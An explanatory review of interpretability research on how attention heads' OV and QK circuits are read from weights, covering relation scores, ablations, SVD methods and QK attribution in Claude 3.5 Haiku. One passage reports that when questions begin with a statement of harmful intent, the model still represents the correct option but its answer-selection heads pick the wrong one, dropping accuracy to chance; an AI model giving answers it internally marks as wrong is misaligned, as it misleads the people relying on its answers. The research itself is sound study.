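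Elhelo and Geva call an operation a relation and represent it as a list of token pairs. The list for "country to capital" includes (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). Other lists pair words with their first letters, verbs with their past tenses, or English words with Spanish ones. A head's relation score is the share of pairs (s, t) for which the target t has one of the k largest entries in the row for the source s.

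Suppose that the targets of four pairs have these ranks in a head's table (the ranks are invented):

| Source | Target | Rank of target in the source's row | In the top 10? | In the top 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt | Cairo | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Santiago | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 23 | No | Yes |

The score is 3/4 = 0.75 with k = 10 and 1 with k = 25. For GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and Pythia, Elhelo and Geva set k to 1 for copying words or names and to 10 for everything else. For Llama 3.1 they used 3 for copying and 25 for the rest, because its vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more versions of each word, including translations, that can fill the top places. Looking for targets among the k smallest entries instead gives a score for suppression.

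The score depends on ranks, not on the size of the entries, so a head that adds 0.01 to the logit of "Paris" can score as high as one that adds 5.

A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. To check this threshold, Elhelo and Geva filled matrices with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the real OV weights in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. Similar embeddings for related words, such as "France" and "Paris", are therefore not enough to explain the scores.

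But 15% is still a low threshold. The Pythia tokenizer left 32 country–capital pairs in which both names are single tokens, so a head needs only five of them to reach it. A head that promoted the same ten capitals after every country would score 10/32, or 31%, without matching any country to its own capital. The problem is worse for relations with few possible answers. A head could score well on "noun to pronoun" by raising "he", "she", "it" and "they" after every noun, and for "word to first letter" in Llama 3.1, the top 25 places can hold nearly the whole alphabet. Comparing heads with random matrices doesn't rule this out, since random matrices are unlikely to favour capitals or letters as a group. Shuffling the pairs, so that France goes with Cairo, would be a better control.

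High scores on "country to capital" don't have this problem. The best head in Pythia 12B scored 0.97, and a head couldn't score that high by promoting the same ten capitals for every country.

Most heads that passed were in the middle and upper layers. The number that passed for a given relation varied a lot between models. For "country to capital", it was 60 in GPT-2 xl, 31 in Pythia 12B, 26 in Llama 3.1 70B and 5 in Llama 3.1 8B. Between 20% and 36% of the heads that passed for anything suppressed at least one relation. In the Llama models, groups of heads share key and value weights, so the OV circuits in a group read the same part of the residual stream. Heads in the same group often implemented or suppressed the same relation.

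### Do the heads write what the table predicts?

Elhelo and Geva first compared the relation scores with the heads' outputs. They put each source word into four short prompts, such as "This is a document about France". They took every head's output at the position of "France", multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether "Paris" was among the k highest logits. The share of pairs that pass is a second score, measured on a running model, and they calculated the correlation between the two scores across the model's heads.

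They did this twice. In the first version, they forced each head to attend only from the word to itself. In the second, the head could attend to the whole prompt as usual. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Relation | Attention forced to the word | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
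| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product by company | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

With forced attention, 16 of the 19 relations had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. The three exceptions, in the last rows of the table, are relations that the model's heads hardly implement, so there was little to correlate. The best head scored 0.10 on "work to location" and 0.18 on "product by company".

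When the head is forced to attend to "France", its output is W_OV applied to the vector at that token, which is nearly the calculation behind the table. The only differences are that the vector has passed through all the earlier layers and that the output includes the value bias. A high correlation therefore shows that the effective embedding is a good substitute for the real residual stream, although the substitution might have failed in a model with 32 layers. The correlation isn't evidence about where the head attends, because the experiment fixes the attention in advance.

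The version with normal attention is only a slightly harder test, because the prompt contains no other country and almost no other words with much content. Scaling an output also leaves its ranking unchanged. If a head gives "France" 5% of its attention and the rest to a first token with a value vector close to zero, its output is about a twentieth of the "France" row, and "Paris" keeps its rank. The head passes the test, although it would contribute very little to a prediction.

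The measurement on the prompts is also taken at "France" itself. To complete "The capital of France is", a head usually has to attend from "is" back to "France", and the correlation doesn't test that step.

Even so, normal attention lowered many of the correlations. Elhelo and Geva take the drop for "word to last letter" as a sign that some heads switch operations depending on context. The drops were often larger in older models. For copying, for example, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.45 in Pythia 6.9B and from 0.95 to 0.65 in GPT-2 xl. But for "country to capital" it stayed at 0.88 or above in all three of the older models they tested.

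The table has rows only for single tokens, but many names span several. Elhelo and Geva collected new pairs with multi-token sources for 11 relations and repeated the test on GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it fell by up to 0.13. For countries and capitals in Pythia 12B with normal attention, it was 0.85 for single tokens and 0.87 for longer names. By the middle layers, the vector at the last token of a long name seems to resemble that of a one-token name closely enough for the same OV circuit to work on both.

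### Removing the heads that score highest

The second test does involve attention. Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "The capital of France is" and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position. If those heads never attended to the country, removing them should not affect the answer. They removed only heads with scores above zero, up to a limit of 150, or 250 in Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads and repeated this five times. They also tested the models without the high-scoring heads on up to five control tasks, which were other relations with similar starting accuracy and less than 15% overlap in heads.

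These are some of the results for Pythia 12B, which has 1,440 heads:

| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | High-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
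| Name copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

From the weights alone, Elhelo and Geva found a set of 75 heads, about 5% of the total, without which the model could not name a single capital. The comparison with removing random heads is not decisive on its own, because the random heads came from anywhere in the model, while the high-scoring ones are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The control tasks help because removing the same 75 heads did not hurt performance on them.

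The test supports the ranking of heads as a group but provides little evidence about any one of them. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B passed the 15% threshold for capitals, so at least 44 of the 75 failed it. Some of the 75 may do nothing for this task. The overlap rule also excludes any control task that depends on many of the same heads, so the test can't show whether a head is used for capitals in particular or for facts about countries in general.

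In the Llama models, the effects were often smaller. Removing 19 heads from Llama 3.1 8B did lower its accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22, but Llama 3.1 70B matched nouns with pronouns 98% of the time both before and after losing 154 heads, and Llama 3.1 8B got slightly better at translating into Spanish after losing 54. Other heads or MLP layers may already do these jobs, or may take over when the heads are removed, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. A high relation score therefore doesn't mean that the head is necessary for the task.

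### Describing heads without a list of relations

A list of 20 relations will miss most of what heads do, so Elhelo and Geva also tried to describe each head from its own table. They first looked for the tokens on which the head has the largest effect, measured by how much the OV matrix lengthens or shortens the token's vector:

**saliency of token t = length of (e_t · W_VO) / length of e_t**

GPT-4o received the 30 tokens with the highest saliency, each with the five outputs that had the largest entries, and a request to describe any pattern or to answer "Unclear". Head 16.11 of Pythia 6.9B, for example, maps "week" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Head 26.2 of GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

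GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general-purpose features that later layers use but output tokens cannot express. They also expect the method to miss operations that no list of token pairs can capture, such as those involving idioms or positions.

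Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, or about 17% of the heads checked, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. It rarely missed a pattern that they saw. Subtracting the 17% from the 62% and adding back the missed patterns suggests that a little under half of the heads have a pattern that people would recognise.

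A recognisable pattern may also cover only a small part of what the head does. Thirty tokens are less than a tenth of a percent of the vocabulary, and GPT-2 xl probably doesn't reserve a whole head for science fiction. An earlier method chose the largest entries anywhere in the table instead of starting from salient tokens. Elhelo and Geva argue that this favours tokens with long embedding vectors and may cover only a few rows. In GPT-2 xl, the mappings that the two methods chose as a head's most prominent overlapped by only 1% on average. Both methods use the same OV circuit, so the description of a head depends heavily on which part of the table one looks at.

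### Heads that other studies had not found

Elhelo and Geva also compared their results with known circuits. MAPS found all the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it found the heads that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had described as copying names or producing capitals. Elhelo and Geva report that it also classified 25 more heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium as implementing the same operations, but the detailed comparison in their appendix lists only 21 for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had already identified six of those 21 as backup name movers. Of the 46 in GPT-2 medium, 31 copy names and 15 map countries to capitals.

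The circuit studies may have overlooked these heads because they tested only one kind of sentence. Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small, which also helps to spell out acronyms, is evidence for this. Its name-copying score, computed from its weights, is 0.88, but when Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head copied the name in only 23% of cases. When the prompt listed names next to copies of themselves, as in "John->John", it did so in 92%.

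The other reading is that many of these heads could copy a name but seldom do. Training adjusts a head's OV circuit only through the sources the head attends to, so if a head rarely attends to names, training does little to shape what it would write for them. The OV matrix still maps every name to something, and a matrix that copies other kinds of words may well copy names too. This could also explain why each of the five name movers and negative name movers passed for many other relations.

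Elhelo and Geva tested whether the additional heads in GPT-2 small copy names when they attend to them. With attention restricted to the name, the scores from the weights correlated at 0.94 with those from the running model. This result is expected under both readings, because they differ only on how often the heads attend to names. That frequency can matter a lot. Gong and colleagues, who also required attention to the right name, kept only eight heads.

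The evidence for capitals is more favourable to the first reading. Removing the top 38 heads for capitals from GPT-2 xl took its accuracy from 0.88 to zero. At least 22 other heads had also passed the threshold, but they could not do the task by themselves, so at least some of the 38 were in regular use. The direct way to settle the question for the name-copying heads would be to run GPT-2 small on ordinary text and record how much attention each head gives to names and how much this changes the predictions.

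One limitation Elhelo and Geva list is that MAPS does not analyze the QK circuit. They suggest adapting the method to QK matrices, which might help find prompts that make a head perform one operation rather than another.

### Splitting the OV matrix into directions

A relation score treats the OV matrix as a whole. Several other methods split it first, using singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

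**W_OV = σ₁ · o₁ · v₁ᵀ + σ₂ · o₂ · v₂ᵀ + …**

Each part reads how much of the direction v is present at the source, multiplies that amount by the strength σ, and writes the result along the direction o. The reading directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions.

Millidge and Black proposed in 2022 to multiply such directions by the unembedding matrix and read off the top tokens, and Campregher and colleagues used the technique on individual heads of GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. Elhelo and Geva object that the technique doesn't account for which inputs go with which outputs. For example, if we reverse the sign of an OV matrix, its strengths stay the same and its directions change at most in sign, which SVD leaves arbitrary anyway. A head that copies names and a head that suppresses them could therefore have identical lists of output tokens, and we would need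 the reading directions to tell them apart.

*Beyond Components* keeps both sides and multiplies each part by a number between zero and one. It trains these numbers on a task so that few parts remain while the model's predictions change as little as possible. The method takes the parts from the weights, but it has to run the model on the task to find which ones matter.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for vision-language models that needs no images. The study used CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and gathers information from them at one summary position, whose final vector represents the image. Gentile and colleagues split the OV matrices in the last four layers into singular directions, then approximated each writing direction as a sum of a few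 concept vectors from CLIP's caption encoder. They chose concepts that fit the direction and resemble one another. The directions are therefore named with words and phrases instead of output tokens. The strongest direction in one head of the last layer was labeled "pink red", "red telephone" and similar phrases, and one in the layer before was labeled "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

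To test the descriptions, they replaced the directions in the last layer with the approximations, and CLIP classified images almost as well as before. They also edited the model to help with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background misleadingly suggests the wrong habitat. A language model picked out directions whose concepts described backgrounds, and the researchers set their strengths to zero:

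| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen using images | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Gentile and colleagues note that what a head contributes also depends on attention, and leave the QK matrices for future work. The edit works without them because a head can't write along a direction whose strength is zero, no matter where it attends. Strengthening a direction to add a behaviour would depend more on attention, and their attempts to do this were less successful. Strengthening task-related directions and weakening the others raised accuracy by at most one percentage point on three datasets.

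OV weights may also be useful outside a head's known job. In four vision-language models, *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) combined the weights of heads that read printed text in images into a single matrix. When applied to parts of an image without text, the matrix translated their content into words better than the logit lens did. The subspace that the matrix reads also affected how the models described images, so the models use this information, though these particular heads may not be what moves it.

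### Adding the QK circuit

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split a head's QK and OV circuits into singular directions. In their account, a source affects a destination strongly only if the two match a pair of QK directions and the source also matches an OV reading direction. In head 25 of layer 11 in Llama 3.2 1B, one pair of QK directions connects words about festivals with words about months and holidays, and two OV directions respond to Christmas and to Halloween. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and this attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the strength of that QK pair to zero. Another QK pair in the head seems to deal with places, so the label "Halloween head" would be incomplete.

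The directions come from the weights, but a language model wrote their descriptions after seeing texts in which each direction was active. Cho and colleagues used the descriptions to predict activity in other texts, and many failed completely. They also warn against reading much into the successes, because the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random directions.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) measured how much OV circuits add to attention when looking for heads that retrieve information from a text when the answer is worded differently. One score used only attention, and the other also used what the head's OV circuit wrote towards the answer. The test was to remove the heads each score ranked highest, so lower performance afterwards meant a better score. With the top 50 heads removed, Qwen3-8B's performance was 0.148 for the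 attention score and zero for the OV score. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 0.346 and 0.077. Two other models showed little difference, and in Gemma 3 27B the attention score did better, with performance at 0.118 after its top 20 heads were removed, against 0.369 for the OV score. Including the OV circuit made the selection more reliable across models, but not better in every one.

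## Induction and answer-selection heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Elhelo and Geva's survey would label as copying any head whose OV circuit promotes the tokens it attends to. Researchers at Anthropic have examined several such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some repeat a name that followed the same word earlier, one ends a line of verse after a rhyme, and some pick the answer to a multiple-choice question. These heads differ almost entirely in their QK circuits.

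### Induction

Induction heads, which already appear in two-layer models, copy the token that followed the current token's last occurrence. They find it using a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came before it.

In the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes these heads in terms of features. If X is a feature for some token or property, prev(X) is a feature indicating that X occurred at the previous position, and say(X) is a feature that makes the model output X.

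| Head | Where it attends | What its OV circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head in a one-layer model | Tokens that would fit here | X becomes say(X) |
| Previous-token head | The position before | X becomes prev(X) |
| Induction head | Positions where prev(current token) is active | X becomes say(X) |

An induction head's OV circuit shows only that the head copies tokens. The rest of the mechanism is also in the weights, but seeing it requires multiplying the induction head's QK matrix by the previous-token head's OV matrix. If the two heads work together, the product tends to have positive eigenvalues.

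This kind of analysis becomes much harder in large models with MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* therefore defines induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit.

Heads that pass can still differ in where they attend. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) examined texts where a token had occurred several times, so an induction head could attend to any of several successors. The induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B differed in which successors they attended to, and this also depended on the context.

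### "Aunt Sally" with frozen attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier attribution graph for this prompt, a diagram made with attention patterns frozen, has a strong edge, or connection, from the "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit at the end. This means the model output "Sally" because it attended to the earlier occurrence of the name.

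This is correct, but Kamath and colleagues don't consider it a useful explanation, because it leaves out why the model attended there and not to "visiting" or "sad". Such graphs also add up the effects of all heads along an edge, so they don't show which heads carried the information. Kamath and colleagues developed a separate calculation to fill each gap.

### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

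QK attribution is a calculation that explains where a head attends. It works because an attention score, before the softmax, is linear in the destination's residual stream and also linear in the source's.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the layer, which gives a dictionary of features with directions f₁, f₂ and so on.
2. Write the residual vector at the destination as a sum of features, with activations a_i, plus a constant bias and an error that the dictionary fails to capture.
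3. Write the vector at the source in the same way, with activations b_j.
4. Put both sums into the formula for the score and multiply out.

**score(d,s) = r(d)ᵀ · W_QK · r(s) = Σ over i, j of a_i · b_j · (f_iᵀ · W_QK · f_j) + terms with a bias or an error**

Every term pairs something at the destination with something at the source, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Researchers can sort the terms by size and read the feature labels in the largest ones. The part in brackets depends only on the QK weights and the dictionary, while a_i and b_j come from running the model on a text.

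A slightly longer prompt shows why pairs are necessary. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is the one that Kamath and colleagues observed between the last "Mary" and "Sue":

| Feature at "Mary" (query) | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" (key) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (key) |
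|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | +3 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | +2 |

The score of 5 comes from two separate matches. If the head compared only one direction in the query with one direction in the key, one row of this table would be a multiple of the other, and it isn't. The head therefore makes at least two comparisons at once, a literal one and a looser one. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. For example, they found that the query's bias interacted with general name features in the key, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

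A list of feature pairs explains the score at one position, but attention also depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to identify the terms that mattered in that comparison.

Researchers are trying other ways to split attention scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into small subspaces that a person can label. Attention scores are high when the query and key align within these subspaces. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now offers graphs with query-key tracing for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

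### A head's share of an edge

To find out which heads matter for an edge, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's loading on it. Suppose a source feature has direction v_s and activation a_s, and a target feature in the next layer has direction v_t and activation a_t. Head h contributes

**a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · W_OV,h · v_s) · A_h(d,s)**

The part in brackets measures how strongly the OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and the last factor is the attention. For example, two heads might have the same OV circuit, with activations of 2 and 1 and an OV term of 3. If one head puts 0.8 of its attention on the source and the other puts 0.05, they contribute 4.8 and 0.3 respectively.

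The formula works only for features in adjacent layers. Information could pass between features many layers apart through any chain of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features after every layer. Influence through the MLP layers is then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the text being analyzed.

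### Why the model attends to "Sally"

A few heads carry most of the edge from "Sally" to "say Sally". The largest feature pairs in these heads amount to two heuristics, attending to names in general and attending to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the keys. They chose the heads with high loadings, between about 3% and 10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" up or down only in those heads' QK circuits. The heads' value vectors still came from the unmodified residual stream, so the information they could copy from "Sally" was unchanged. When the researchers removed the features from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

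This is very direct evidence that the OV circuit is not enough to explain a behaviour, because the behaviour disappeared while the OV weights and the content at "Sally" stayed the same. However, the test covers only one prompt and changed many heads at once. Kamath and colleagues suspect that so many were needed because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough to produce the same effect.

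Someone looking only at the OV circuits would describe both these heads and the name movers as name-copying heads. But these heads attend to a name because of the word before it, while name movers avoid attending to a name because it is repeated.

The information that "Sally" follows "Aunt" comes from an earlier group of heads. Their OV circuits turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature, so someone who read only these circuits would reasonably call them previous-token heads. On this prompt, their largest feature pairs match a first name in the query with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. The heads seem to attend to a title partly because the current word is a name. This match can't fully explain their attention, because it would not single out the right title in a text with several titled names. Position probably does, but Kamath and colleagues leave its role for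 later work.

### A head that matches rhymes

The "Aunt" in the example occurs twice in the same form, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* suggested that induction heads in larger models also work when the earlier token only resembles the current one. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to look for such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first ranked heads by an induction score, which is the average attention a head gives, in ordinary text, to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The early-layer heads they found this way often copy literally. Heads in the middle layers tend to match more loosely, so the score misses much of what they do, since it counts only exact repeats.

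One of these heads works on poetry. In a text where one line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so this is not a literal repeat. QK attribution shows that the query contains a feature for a vowel sound at the end of a line, which interacts with a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound.

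Luger and colleagues also split the head's output into pairs of features, each with one feature at the source and one in the output. The largest pair connects "current token is a newline" with "say a newline", exactly as in a literal induction head. The head's output adds only a prediction that the line will end here and carries no information about "dream". The rhyme affects only where the head attends.

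Someone reading the OV circuit would call this a copying head and might guess from the newline entry that it helps with line breaks, but would see nothing to suggest rhyme. The same head also does ordinary induction, for example attending from the "'m" of "I'm" to the word that followed an earlier "I'm", and a reader could not distinguish the two uses from the OV circuit. Other heads in the model match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

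Loose matching can require a different OV circuit when the continuation has to change as well. The poetry head can copy the newline as it is, but a head that helps to translate has to produce a word that isn't in the text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) points out that the original and its translation may not even have the same number of tokens, as when a French phrase of four tokens becomes the two tokens of "potatoes". In four open models, the paper identifies heads that copy single tokens and concept-level induction heads, which copy a representation of a whole word's meaning. These two kinds of head move different things, so their OV circuits should help to tell them apart, whereas the label "copying" covers both.

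### Choosing an answer

Multiple-choice questions depend even more on where the model attends. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. With frozen attention, the explanation is again that it said "B" because it attended to "B". Jermyn and colleagues remark that all the interesting logic is in choosing which answer to attend to.

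*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) recounts that earlier work had found "correct letter heads", which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option. Inspired by such findings, Anthropic's researchers had guessed at a mechanism with four steps:

1. An earlier head copies the information "B" from the label to the text of its option, "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
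3. At the end of the prompt, a head's query matches that feature, and the head copies "B" from "1945".
4. This leads later heads to attend to the label "B" itself.

The QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues support the third step. In the heads that carried the edges, "correct answer" features in the key interacted with the query's bias and with query features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due. The bias makes the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and the query features strengthen this tendency when the model has to choose an answer.

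They then intervened on the keys at each option's tokens. In one test they reduced the "correct answer" features at B. In two others they also added these features at one of the wrong options, A or C. They take the resulting changes in the model's answer as support for the mechanism. It is less clear how the "correct answer" features arise. These features seem to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features at the words of the question, but the dictionary's errors hide most of the connections between positions.

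An OV table of tokens also can't fully capture the third step. The column for "1945" could show that the head promotes "1945", but not that it promotes "B" from that position, because "B" is there only if an earlier head has put it there. The OV circuit is copying what the earlier head added, not the token at that position. Someone who looked only at the OV weights would call this a copying head and couldn't tell that it chooses answers.

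### When the heads choose the wrong answer

In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues call heads that work this way answer selection heads, and describe a case where the heads select badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they began each question with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, roughly chance.

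The model still represented which option was correct: in 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature remained more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But the heads often attended more to the wrong option and copied its letter. This rules out the explanation that the heads copied the right letter and a later layer reversed the choice.

Goel and colleagues traced this to a query feature that is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. They measured how strongly it interacts with key features in one of the heads, compared with 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with features for harmful phrases was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, which reduces attention, while its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. The harmful phrases therefore lower the right option's score without removing its "correct answer"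 feature.

Suppressing the refusal feature returned accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. On the key side, adding the harm feature to the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%, but removing it from the right option did not reliably help. Some of the interaction involved parts of the residual stream that the dictionary had not captured.

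These experiments did not alter any OV circuit. The same heads copied the right letter without the threat but often copied the wrong one when the threat was present, so even "copies the correct answer" would not accurately describe what their OV circuits do.

### Questions that come after the options

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that marking the correct option can't be the whole mechanism. A transformer processes text from left to right, so if the options come before the question, it can't determine which one to mark when it processes them. The same holds for the first option when its correctness depends on the second, as when the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors.

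The post reports tests of three Llama 3 models, each on a type of question it could answer with the options either before or after the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for instance, got 98.6% of easy science questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In all three models, the heads with the largest direct effects were the same in both orders and ranked the same. The post concludes that the models mainly use some other mechanism.

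That conclusion goes further than a list of heads can support. The list records which heads write the answer, and heads that copy a label would write it whether the question came first or last, however they came to attend to it. When the question comes last, the query could carry the content of the right answer and match it against the options. The post concedes that a circuit with "correct answer" features might use the same heads, in which case its test would miss it. The post also didn't examine Claude. But it shows that the mark cannot be necessary in general, and the QK attributions from a prompt with the question first don't show what replaces it.

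### One job or many?

Luger and colleagues then looked at one answer-selection head on ordinary text. Multiple-choice questions are rare in such text, and none of the examples where the head attended most strongly was one. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, so the researchers compared feature pairs across examples.

In every example Luger and colleagues examined, the OV circuit copied the content stored at the source. The QK circuit matched a key feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. In a multiple-choice question, the marked content is the correct option. They found the same arrangement in a sentiment-classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers. They concluded that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying which item is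 about to come up.

The features were entirely different each time. For example, the query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore perform one general function, or several separate functions that follow the same template.

They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features whose keys point in a similar direction. Even unrelated features can have similar keys. Suppose a key has a single coordinate, the sum of two coordinates of the residual stream. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both give a key of 1, so the head cannot distinguish them.

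The features closest to "correct answer" in key space mostly marked relevant content in other ways and were not specific to multiple choice. They were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, so the key weights had brought them together. The query weights did the same for features on the query side. Because key vectors have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, some features will land near one another by chance, but chance would not explain why the nearest ones have related meanings. When Luger and colleagues repeated the analysis for year features in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

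This is evidence for a single job, and the OV circuit could not have supplied it, because copying looks the same whether a head has one reason to attend or several. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that where information moves is linked to what information moves. Their trained units, which represent both together, were easier to interpret than units whose content had been fixed without regard to attention. Counting a head's jobs from only one of its circuits could therefore divide them wrongly.

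Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one thing, but they say they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is loose enough that many others could be made to fit. They don't yet have a description precise enough to check against every example in a dataset and look for exceptions.

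## Heads that compare two things before they write

An answer-selection head copies content that the model has already marked as relevant. In some other heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attention score is the result of a comparison. Some of these heads attend to an earlier word only if the current word fits it, and others only if it doesn't. The comparison happens in the QK circuit, so reading the OV weights alone can't reveal it, and reading both sets of weights may not be enough.

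### Yellow bananas and red bananas

Kamath and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They found no clear evidence for the method they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the word "banana", mostly from general noun features, which did not differ between the two prompts in a way that explained the answers. The heads carrying the input did differ, and the researchers call those in the yellow case concordance heads and those in the red case discordance heads.

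QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, showed what separates them. "Yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. "Red" and "banana" did the reverse. With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| | "yellow" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance head's attention to "banana" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
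| Added to "plausible property" | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Discordance head's attention to "banana" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Added to "discordant statement" | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

The OV circuits turn features at "banana" into "plausible property" in one set of heads and "discordant statement" in the other, although Kamath and colleagues don't yet know exactly which features the circuits use as input. Someone who read only a concordance head's OV circuit would see that attending to "banana" produces "plausible property", whatever colour the text mentions.

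The same limitation made a one-layer head promote "keep at mind". It does no harm here because the amount the head writes encodes the result of the comparison.

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues changed only the queries of these heads, adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

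The same heads respond to arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 becomes a 6. At "23", the query contains features for numbers that are 5 apart. These interact with the "5" in the key to raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores. With a "6", the effects reverse. Again, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model calculates the sum first. It seems to recognise a sequence that goes up in fives.

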